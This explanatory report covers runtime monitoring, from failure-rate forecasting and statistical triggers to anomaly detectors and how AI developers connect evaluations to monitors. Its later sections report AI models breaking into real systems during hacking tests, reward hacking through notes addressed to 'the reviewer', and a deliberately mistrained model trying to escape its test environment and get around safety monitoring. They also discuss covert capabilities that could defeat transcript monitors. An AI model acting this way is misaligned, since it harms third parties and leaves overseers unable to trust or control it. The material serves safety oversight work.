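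Evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour is limited. When the audit was run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it showed that it would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is only one common behaviour that the team already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses, assuming the audit never overlooks a type that appears at least ten times.

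Outside auditors have no access to private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found that it gave a rough idea of which failures were common and which were rare. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, against 1.75 with recent private data. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors with WildChat were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

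According to OpenAI, the method works only for failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so testing a request once can miss a harmful answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

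Sampling every request 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes refusals less likely. They sample from the unsafe version and correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. With *k* answers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the estimate is:

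(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *h* is 1 if a grader calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, *p* is the answer's probability under the original model, and *q* is its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each harmful answer then adds 0.0005 to the sum, for a total of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000. If the 500 answers had been sampled from the original model instead, probably none would have been harmful.

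The unsafe version has to stay close to the original model. If it mostly produces harmful answers that the original would practically never give, their weights are almost zero and the estimate depends on the few samples with larger weights. Angell and colleagues therefore search for how strongly to change the model to get the most stable estimate, and can switch back to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

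Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.02%. Another model reworded the request 25 times without trying to trick Qwen, and the estimate for the worst version was 45%. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

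The team used the estimates for many prompts to forecast the worst case in later use. If a share *F* of prompts has a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts has a higher risk is 1 − *F*ⁿ. With *F* at 99.9% and 1,000 new prompts, that chance is 63%. The forecasts fitted well when the team estimated *F* from 30% of its reworded prompts and tested on the other 70%. But the team split the prompts at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both sets, which makes forecasting easier than in a real deployment with new topics.

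The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. A developer with that access could use the method to estimate the chance of a harmful answer per dangerous request, and use a monitor to count those requests. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 such requests arrive each day, the developer should expect one harmful answer every ten days. If the requests rise to 20,000 a day, the developer should expect two a day, and can see this from the monitor's count before anyone finds a harmful answer.

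### From a forecast to a trigger

Suppose the forecast for some failure is 2 per 100,000 conversations, and the monitor finds 9 in the first 100,000 after release. If the failures are independent and the forecast is exactly right, 9 or more would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 times, so the count looks like a clear cause for alarm.

But forecasts are rarely exact. If this one could be too low by a factor of five, the true rate could be 10 per 100,000, and 9 failures would not be unusual. The trigger therefore has to allow for error in the forecast as well as chance. The table shows the lowest trigger, in failures per 100,000 conversations, that would cause a false alarm at most 1% of the time. It also shows how likely that trigger is to detect a true rate of 14 per 100,000, seven times the forecast.

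| Forecast may be too low by a factor of | Highest rate that fits the forecast | Trigger | Chance of detecting a rate of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exactly right) | 2 | 7 failures | 99% |
| 2 | 4 | 10 failures | 89% |
| 5 | 10 | 19 failures | 12% |

More data does not solve this. In a million conversations, the forecast is 20 failures, and allowing for a fivefold error raises the limit to 100, so a count of 90 is still consistent with the forecast. Only a better forecast or a different reference point helps. The errors of earlier forecasts in the same category are a reasonable guide to how large the allowance should be. For calculator hacking, the allowance would be so large that the forecast could hardly be used to set a trigger.

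A developer can instead use the first few weeks of real traffic as the reference point. This removes the simulation's error, but it treats whatever the model does in those weeks as normal. The developer therefore needs a second trigger at the highest failure rate the safety case allows, whatever the forecast was. If the safety case allows 5 failures per 100,000, the developer should act on 9 even if the forecast was poor.

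Rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of this, and changes in what people ask may explain more. A trigger that allows only for random variation would raise an alarm when people's requests change during exam season, even if the model hasn't changed.

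Failures may also come in clusters. Nine failures from one persistent user may be a single event, so they are weaker evidence that the rate has risen than nine failures from nine users. Counting affected users instead of messages partly solves this problem.

### How long it takes to confirm a small rise

The self-driving car from the section on safety cases had a trigger set 10% above the rate of missed pedestrians in testing. Suppose that rate is one miss per 1,000 miles. The fleet would need to drive roughly 640,000 miles to detect a rise to 1.1 misses per 1,000 miles with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real rise.

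Over that distance, the old rate would produce an average of 640 misses, with a standard deviation of about √640, or 25, so the count would exceed 682 only 5% of the time. The higher rate would produce an average of 704 and exceed 682 about 80% of the time. Over 64,000 miles, the averages would be 64 and 70, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A hundred cars that each drive 200 miles a day need 32 days to cover the distance, while a single car would need almost nine years. Larger changes take far fewer miles to confirm. Confirming that the rate has doubled takes about 10,000 miles, which the same hundred cars cover in half a day.

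The calculation assumes that engineers know the old rate exactly. If they measured it by counting 100 misses over 100,000 test miles, the true rate could easily be 20% higher or lower, so a 10% rise on the road would be weak evidence that the rate had changed. To detect a 10% rise, they would need about 1.3 million miles in testing and the same distance in use.

### Checking the count every day

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single check. If a developer tests each week's data separately at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, even if nothing has changed. Repeatedly testing the accumulated data also inflates the rate, though more slowly. In a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), a standard method with a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when used once, but soon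 exceeded it when run repeatedly as data arrived. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks keeps the overall rate within the limit. However, this method treats each check as if it used new data, even though the data overlap, so real problems take longer to detect.

Sequential tests solve this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, as the betting monitor for the slipping robot does. The classical test, from Wald in 1945, compares two rates. For the forecast of 2 failures per 100,000 conversations, a developer might test against a rate of 10 per 100,000. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 5, because a failure is five times as likely under the higher rate. Each conversation without a failure lowers it very slightly, and 100,000 of them divide it by about 3,000. If the developer accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, the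 alarm again goes off when the score reaches 100.

Three failures in the first 1,000 conversations would bring the score to about 115 and trigger the alarm before the other 99,000 took place. The test still assumes the forecast is right, so the lower of the two rates has to include an allowance for error.

Wald's test requires a probability model of the data, which is reasonable for counts of rare, independent failures but not for every measure of performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that needs only a loss with a known maximum, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It raises an alarm when:

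*L*ₜ > *U* + ε

*U* is an upper bound on the error rate before release, calculated once from test data. *L*ₜ is a lower bound on the average error rate since release, updated with each new case *t*. The tolerance ε is the rise in error rate the developer is willing to ignore. The lower bound is time-uniform, which means its stated probability covers all the times someone might check it, taken together. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities.

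Suppose a classifier made errors in 8% of 1,000 test cases, and the upper bound on its error rate is 10.5%. Adding a tolerance of 5 percentage points gives a threshold of 15.5%. If the classifier then makes errors in 20% of the first 200 real cases, the lower bound might be 12%, so the monitor does not raise an alarm yet. If the error rate stays at 20% for 1,000 cases, the lower bound might reach 16%, and the alarm goes off.

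The test does not raise an alarm for changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only shifting the digits within the image, which looks harmless to people, consistently pushed the error rate past the threshold. With photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog did so consistently. A monitor for unfamiliar images could have raised an alarm for every distortion.

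The average error rate since release can be slow to reflect a sudden change. If the classifier has handled 10,000 cases with 8% errors and the rate then jumps to 30%, it takes more than 5,000 further cases for the average to pass 15.5%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test is triggered. This method will eventually raise false alarms, but if each test has a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, the average wait for one is at least 1,000 steps.

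The test also requires knowing which answers were wrong, though this information may arrive late. A later paper, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), addresses the case where it never arrives. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, suggest recording before release how often a model gives each possible answer to the same question, as a baseline for later monitoring. If a model approved a loan application in 70% of runs before an update and 55% afterwards, the comparison shows that something has changed but not which answer is right.

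For a chatbot, people can supply the missing judgements by reviewing a sample of conversations, but this does not work for rare failures. At 2 failures per 100,000 conversations, reviewers who read a random 1% would find, on average, one failure for every 5 million conversations the chatbot has. An automated grader therefore has to read all the traffic, and the reviewers' time is better spent on the conversations it flags and the kinds where it is most likely to miss a failure.

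## Which monitors should be built first?

Proofs, safety cases, red-team findings and forecasts can yield far more candidate monitors than a team can build, and those monitors could raise more alarms than its staff can answer. Which ones to build first depends on how likely each assumption is to fail, how much harm the failure would do, and whether a monitor could prevent it.

### What a monitor is worth

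The expected value of a monitor over a period, such as a year, is the harm it prevents minus the cost of its false alarms:

*V* = (*p* × *h* × *d* × *r*) − (*n* × *c*)

- *p* is the probability that the assumption fails.
- *h* is the harm if it fails and nobody responds.
- *d* is the probability that the monitor detects the failure.
- *r* is the probability that, after detection, the response comes in time and works.
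- *n* is the number of false alarms, and *c* is the cost of each one.

Engineers can also subtract the cost of building and running the monitor. If an assumption can fail several times a year, *p* becomes the expected number of failures.

The following example uses invented numbers. A company runs driverless shuttles and can build one monitor this year. It expresses all harm, including injuries, in dollars.

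| Assumption | *p* | *h* | *d* | *r* | Harm prevented | Cost of false alarms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera lenses stay clean | 90% | $20,000 | 90% | 100% | $16,200 | $5,000 | $11,200 |
| Roads are free of ice | 10% | $2,000,000 | 80% | 90% | $144,000 | $20,000 | $124,000 |
| Nobody steps out from between parked cars just ahead | 30% | $5,000,000 | 90% | 5% | $67,500 | $100,000 | −$32,500 |

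The ice monitor should be built first. A dirty lens is the most likely failure, but it mostly causes scrapes and delays. Failure of the pedestrian assumption has by far the largest expected harm, $1.5 million a year, but a monitor for it would cost more than it saves because the shuttle usually detects the person too late to stop.

The probabilities will often be guesses, so it helps to check how wrong they would have to be to change the order. Here the ice monitor stays first unless the chance of ice is below about 2%, so a team that is confident the chance is higher than that does not need a better estimate.

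When two monitors detect the same failures, their values can't be added together. If the shuttles already have a temperature warning that would prevent half of the ice accidents, a new ice monitor is worth only the additional accidents it would prevent. The team should therefore recalculate the values of the remaining monitors after building each one.

### Finding the failure rates that matter

For hardware, engineers usually have a value for *p* from a handbook or the manufacturer, but that value may not hold where the system operates. *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* (Jaradat and Punnekkat, 2018) uses a fault tree to decide which of these failure rates to monitor.

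Their example is a driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory where people also work. The hazard is that it stops detecting obstacles while moving. Two lidars send data to one control system, and either lidar alone is enough. The vehicle therefore stops detecting obstacles if both lidars fail, or if the control system or its power supply fails.

Jaradat and Punnekkat calculate two numbers for each component. Risk achievement worth is how many times likelier the hazard becomes if the component has definitely failed. Sensitivity is how far the component's failure rate could rise before the hazard exceeds its permitted probability. In the example, the calculated probability is 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ and the limit is 10⁻⁷. (The calculation covers a year, while the safety standard sets its limit per hour, so the example is stricter than it needs to be.)

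| Component | Failures per hour | If it fails, the hazard is likelier by a factor of | Its failure rate could rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 13.6 million | 8.5 |
| Wiring from battery to control system | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 13.6 million | 1.6 |
| Each lidar | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 26 | about 8,100 |

A lidar is 500 times as likely to fail as the control system, but the vehicle can continue with the other lidar, so Jaradat and Punnekkat give the control system the highest priority. The wiring looks like an even better choice on these figures, because it matters just as much and has much less room to get worse. Jaradat and Punnekkat let engineers adjust the ranking, for instance when the engineers trust a component's stated failure rate, but they give no such reason for ranking the wiring lower.

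For each monitored component, the team writes a safety contract that records the acceptable range of failure rates and the parts of the fault tree and safety case that depend on that range. If the observed rate falls outside the range, the team knows which parts of the argument to revisit.

The example also shows a limit of the method, which is that some failure rates are too low to measure. Even at the highest rate its contract allows, the control system would fail about once in 290 billion hours, and a thousand vehicles running day and night would need more than 30,000 years to accumulate that many. Years without a failure would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether the stated rate is right, but a single failure would be strong evidence that it is wrong.

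The other limit is that the tree treats the lidars as independent. If one in a hundred failures of a lidar had a cause that disables both, such as thick dust, those shared failures alone would use up about two thirds of the remaining margin. Monitoring whether the lidars fail together is therefore more important than monitoring the failure rate of either one. Jaradat and Punnekkat require engineers to add shared causes to the tree as separate events, but their example contains none for the lidars.

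### Why an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms

The number of false alarms, *n*, depends mainly on how much harmless activity the monitor checks. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 10 million conversations are harmful. A monitor that flags 99% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones will find 99 of the 100 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. If reviewers need five minutes per alarm, they will spend more than 800 hours to find those 99 conversations.

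*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of penetration testing with language models, does this calculation with odds. Before the monitor runs, the odds that a conversation is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. An alarm multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the ratio is 0.99/0.001 = 990, so the odds after an alarm are only about 1 to 100.

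Detecting all 100 harmful conversations instead of 99 would barely change these odds. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on how the company responds to each one. If the chatbot declines to answer and the user can rephrase, the monitor interrupts one conversation in a thousand. If each alarm suspended an account, the company would wrongly suspend up to 10,000 accounts. When most alarms are false, the response to a single alarm should be mild and easy to reverse.

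### Cheap filters and second checks

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 94 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half of the alarms are real. The second check also wrongly dismisses about five harmful conversations.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. If the second check repeated the first one's mistake in 30% of the false alarms, more than 3,000 would remain instead of 100. *Agentic Security* warns that mistakes are repeated in this way when both checks use the same language model with different prompts. If the second check repeated every mistake, it would only add delay.

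Staging also saves money, as in Anthropic's system described earlier. The first stage can flag many harmless exchanges because flagged exchanges are checked again rather than refused. In the first two-stage version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first stage still accounted for about 77% of the system's computing cost because it had to read everything, which is why replacing it with a probe that costs almost nothing to run saved so much.

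Google DeepMind uses a probe differently, to decide which requests a language model needs to check. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for requests that could help with cyberattacks. It relies on the probe when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a language model. One such combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. It did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

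If a filter decides which inputs reach the main detector, the detector can't catch anything the filter drops. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested lightweight filters for a system that finds pop-ups and other overlays on web pages. When the filters halved the number of pages sent to the main detector, the system missed about a third of the real overlays. The paper recommends running the main detector on every page when missing an overlay would have serious consequences.

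A designer can restrict what the first stage may decide. In *HydroJEV* (2026), which covers attacks and faults in water networks, a fast AI model can classify an event as harmless. In the version backed by a language model, the system accepts that classification only if a separate check confirms it. All other events go to the language model, including those for which the fast model returns no answer.

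Filters trained on past failures can be especially weak against new ones. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this by leaving whole families of website attacks out of the training data. One family, path traversal, tries to reach files outside the folders a website makes public. A fast AI model called Jev escalated 99% of these attacks for closer review when it read every request. The share fell to 19% when a simple trained filter passed only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev.

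A filter based on general rules, with no training on attack data, did much better. With this filter in front, the system escalated 97% of the path traversal attacks and at least 89% of every other family left out of training. But it escalated only 29% of recent attacks that bypass a login, because most of those requests looked normal under the rules. For a service with ten million requests a day, running Jev on everything would cost about $93,000 a year, which may be cheaper than using a filter if one missed attack could cost millions.

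### Should a monitor look for anything unusual?

Every candidate monitor in the shuttle example started with an assumption that somebody had identified. Defenders of general anomaly detection argue that such a list misses whatever nobody foresaw, so they would add anomaly monitors, as Rushby proposed, to detect departures from normal operation. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) supports such monitoring because it is so difficult to verify a neural network completely.

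These monitors can also be quick to train and run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) presents one for language-model agents. The monitor learns only from successful runs and needs no rules. It trains in 1.7 seconds and adds about 0.2 milliseconds per step.

Critics object that unusual inputs can be harmless and dangerous ones can look ordinary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, an image classifier was right 94% of the time on ordinary pictures and still 80% of the time on noticeably brightened ones. A monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures would mostly discard correct answers.

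Better detection of unfamiliar images cannot by itself catch all of a classifier's errors. The same study simulated a perfect detector of such images, using labels that no real detector would have. Even when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects the classifier had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It did worse with altered images and deliberate attacks.

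*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that real detectors are far from perfect. Many measure how uncertain a network is, or how far its internal features are from those it produced in training, but neither quantity shows whether an input is new. In the paper's experiment, a network was trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed the features that separate cats from dogs. A standard detector did barely better than chance at recognising dogs as new.

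Li, Lu and colleagues add that developers often want a network to handle unfamiliar inputs, such as scans from another hospital, and not just flag them. These aims can conflict. When the researchers trained a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered but recognisable ones fell by more than 10%.

### What experiments on safety tasks found

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could recognise images in which a detector had missed a person. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. When three standard anomaly detectors were each used as the monitor and set to reject 5% of safe images, it found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the accepted images. With a monitor trained on examples of the detector's failures, that figure rose to 84.5%.

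Most of that advantage disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as cartoons, sketches and bad-weather images. On these, the trained monitor averaged 34.2% and the best anomaly detector 32.8%, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. On sketches, an anomaly detector did better than the trained monitor. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its results do not support that.

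In the newest of these experiments, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, April 2026) combined three monitors for an aircraft landing system's network, which locates the runway in camera images. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain. The second, an anomaly monitor, checks four properties of the image, such as brightness. The third, an out-of-model-scope monitor, compares the network's internal activity with its activity during correct detections.

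The network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 simulated images. The table shows the share of wrong detections and the share of correct detections that each monitor rejected, recalculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Wrong detections rejected | Correct detections rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 23% | 20% |
| Anomaly | 20% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

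On these images, the anomaly monitor was hardly better than rejecting detections at random. The internal-activity monitor was clearly better, but it missed four errors in five. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors but also discarded 39% of the correct detections. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors leave a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

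The anomaly monitor was much more useful on images the team had deliberately damaged. With moderate random noise, the network was wrong 60% of the time. The anomaly monitor rejected every image, while the monitor of internal activity caught only about 6% of the errors. But in heavy artificial fog, the network was still right about 70% of the time, and the anomaly monitor rejected nearly all of the network's correct detections. The monitor seems to detect that conditions have changed, but not which results are wrong. It was deliberately simple, so a more advanced one might do better.

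A list of known failures can also help a monitor recognise new ones. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, used AI models to sort recordings of failures into types, such as driving too close to the car ahead. They gave this list of types to a monitor that predicts crashes from dashcam videos. They measured the monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures detected and has a maximum of 100.

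The monitor scored 71.4 with the list and 54.1 without it, while a language model looking for anomalies scored 12.3. On videos from a different collection, the scores were 77.9, 69.6 and 49.7 respectively. This is some evidence that such lists work beyond the cases used to build them, although crashes in a new collection are usually still of familiar types. With the list, the monitor gave its warning 0.6 seconds ahead on average, which is often too late for a driver to react.

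This evidence favours starting with monitors for specific findings, which can trigger a fallback, and then adding an anomaly monitor. The anomaly monitor can log most unusual cases, as Rushby suggested, and trigger a fallback only for extreme changes, such as a camera that suddenly produces noise.

An engineer can use past failures to estimate how many more failures the anomaly monitor would detect. If 6 of the last 30 failures were not on anyone's list of expected failures, and the monitor flags 3 of those 6 when run on the old records, it would detect about an additional 10% of failures. This estimate is rough because the 30 include only failures that somebody noticed.

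### When a monitor is the wrong answer

A risk can be important even if a monitor for it has a low or negative value, and narrowing the system's use may reduce the risk more than monitoring would. The shuttle company's largest expected harm came from people stepping out between parked cars, and a monitor would hardly reduce it. Suppose the company instead lowers its speed limit on streets with parked cars from 30 to 15 km/h, which cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. If the change prevents 80% of the expected harm and slower journeys cost $200,000 a year, it is worth $1 million, far more than any of the three monitors.

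Some gaps are easy to close with more testing before release. If a robot's developers never tried it at dusk, a monitor that stops it whenever the light fades will interrupt work every evening. A few evenings of tests could show that the robot works well in that light or exactly where it begins to fail. Monitoring makes more sense when the situation is too rare, varied or dangerous to test properly.

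Frequent failures usually call for redesigning the system. Even a perfect monitor on the runway network would have to reject at least a fifth of the network's results. Retraining can help more when developers know the types of failure. Gupta and colleagues retrained an indoor robot with new data from the kinds of place where it had crashed, and its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same amount of data from random places reduced it only to 34%.

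The system also needs to be redesigned when the monitor has no independent signal, as with the water tank whose only level sensor read too low. Jaradat and Punnekkat suggest adding a backup for a part that fails more often than expected, or replacing it with a more reliable one.

The formula gives the harm a monitor prevents but doesn't determine whether the remaining harm is acceptable. The ice monitor prevents 72% of the expected harm from ice and leaves $56,000 a year. If the limit in the safety case is lower, the company needs another safeguard, even though the monitor is worth building. If no combination of monitors, restrictions and repairs brings the risk below the limit, the developer should postpone the release. The developer should also postpone it if a monitor is ready but nobody is available to answer its alarms, because *r* is then zero.

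## Do AI developers connect their evaluation findings to their monitors?

Three kinds of public documents help answer this question. A system card describes how a new model performed in tests. A risk report assesses the danger a company's models pose, taking its safeguards into account. A safety framework is a standing policy that names dangerous abilities and sets out what the company will do if a model acquires them.

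A complete chain would link a test finding to the remaining problem, then to a monitor, a trigger and a response. Developers publish parts of such chains, usually giving more detail about the findings than the triggers. Most of the broken chains below are Anthropic's, partly because of its openness. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a 2026 article in The Next Web, notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

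### A known failure that few monitors covered

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and recklessness as likely causes of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Motivated reasoning is interpreting evidence in a way that lets the model keep a convenient belief. Recklessness is a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's system cards had already described both failures in Claude models.

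The company already monitored the coding agents its staff used, but it admits that this monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. A developer that reviews 1% of test runs has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one of three incidents. The earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar.

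Anthropic then built a monitor with all the parts that earlier sections called for. A classifier checks whether a model in a test environment aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has now completed the chain from finding to response for these tests, but only after the failure had caused harm.

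Anthropic also asks outside testers to give their monitor a description of what each exercise permits and to end any run that goes beyond it, so the monitor's criterion comes directly from the conditions of the test. It also warns that agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible or its target is offline. An offline target could therefore serve as an early signal, before the model has done anything wrong.

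### Flags that people dismissed

Anthropic also monitors training for reward hacking. In February 2026, it noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught the model to do this.

By spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month, flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking, and returned them to use only after someone had fixed them. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in use too long. In the formula from the previous section, this was a failure to respond to a problem the monitor had detected.

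An Anthropic experiment suggests why these flags matter after release. The company trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. Because the training was deliberately bad, the result doesn't show how much harm a few flawed tasks would do. But it is a good reason to treat reward hacking in training as an early warning, and to monitor a model more closely in use if it cheated often.

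### A monitor that was switched off

Anthropic had a finding about biological weapons, a monitor for the risk and a response in place. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledges that its models may significantly help people trying to build such weapons, and its classifiers are meant to block that help. The weakness in this setup was the assumption that the classifiers were running.

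From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no one reviewing the logs could have noticed the gap.

Anthropic later had another of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 records as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming records, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

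Anthropic published its first risk report in February, while the classifiers were still off. In it, the company did not treat the contractor platforms as a place where misuse could happen, and it rated the risk as very low. It has since raised that rating to low.

The company could have found this problem by comparing the number of exchanges its models answered with the number its classifiers scored, which differed by about 400,000 a day. A better classifier would not have helped. This check requires no judgement about content, and any developer whose safety case relies on a classifier could run it.

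### The assumption behind the other monitors

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in numbered claims, much like a safety case. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without showing it. Later claims state that harm from several kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated. An appendix describes the monitors for the company's internal use of its models, tests of those monitors, and their limitations.

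Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* sets out the evidence for the first claim. In tests, the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving only at chosen moments. Anthropic agrees that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. A model with strong covert capabilities could get past the monitors those claims depend on.

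The report lists as limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and may recognise tests more often than it believes. Mowshowitz objects that a model able to hide its abilities might also hide them in the tests. He also doubts the general argument that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it did not notice the hacking incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

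A developer could still use the test scores by repeating the four tests on every new model and setting a level at which it would stop counting its transcript monitors as evidence of safety. It should set that level well below the point where a model could evade the monitors, because some of the ability may not show up in tests. Accidental training on a model's written reasoning is another reason to repeat the tests. Anthropic found that this had happened in a fraction of its runs, and the same kind of mistake taught Google's model to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

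### When the measurement is close to the threshold

Reaching a threshold in a safety framework triggers a response from the whole company. Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research, because very fast progress could leave too little time to make new models safe. Two reviews by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, came to focus mainly on whether Anthropic had reached that threshold.

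The February risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It found the survey's sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noted that the report had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said the report had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR recommended a better survey and more leading indicators.

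In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

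With an estimate of 1.97, an error of 2% could put the true figure above a factor of 2. The solution in the earlier sections was to set the trigger somewhat below the limit. If Anthropic had planned to act at 1.7, say, it would not have mattered much whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed.

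Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. According to The Next Web, its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who might build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and the company says its models do not meet it. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, since early ones are often badly worded, but argues that the bar for relaxing a rule should be much higher, particularly when a model is about to reach it.

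### What outside reviewers could see and publish

METR's two reviews of the August report show a trade-off between access and openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had no other records to check whether the monitors worked as described. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

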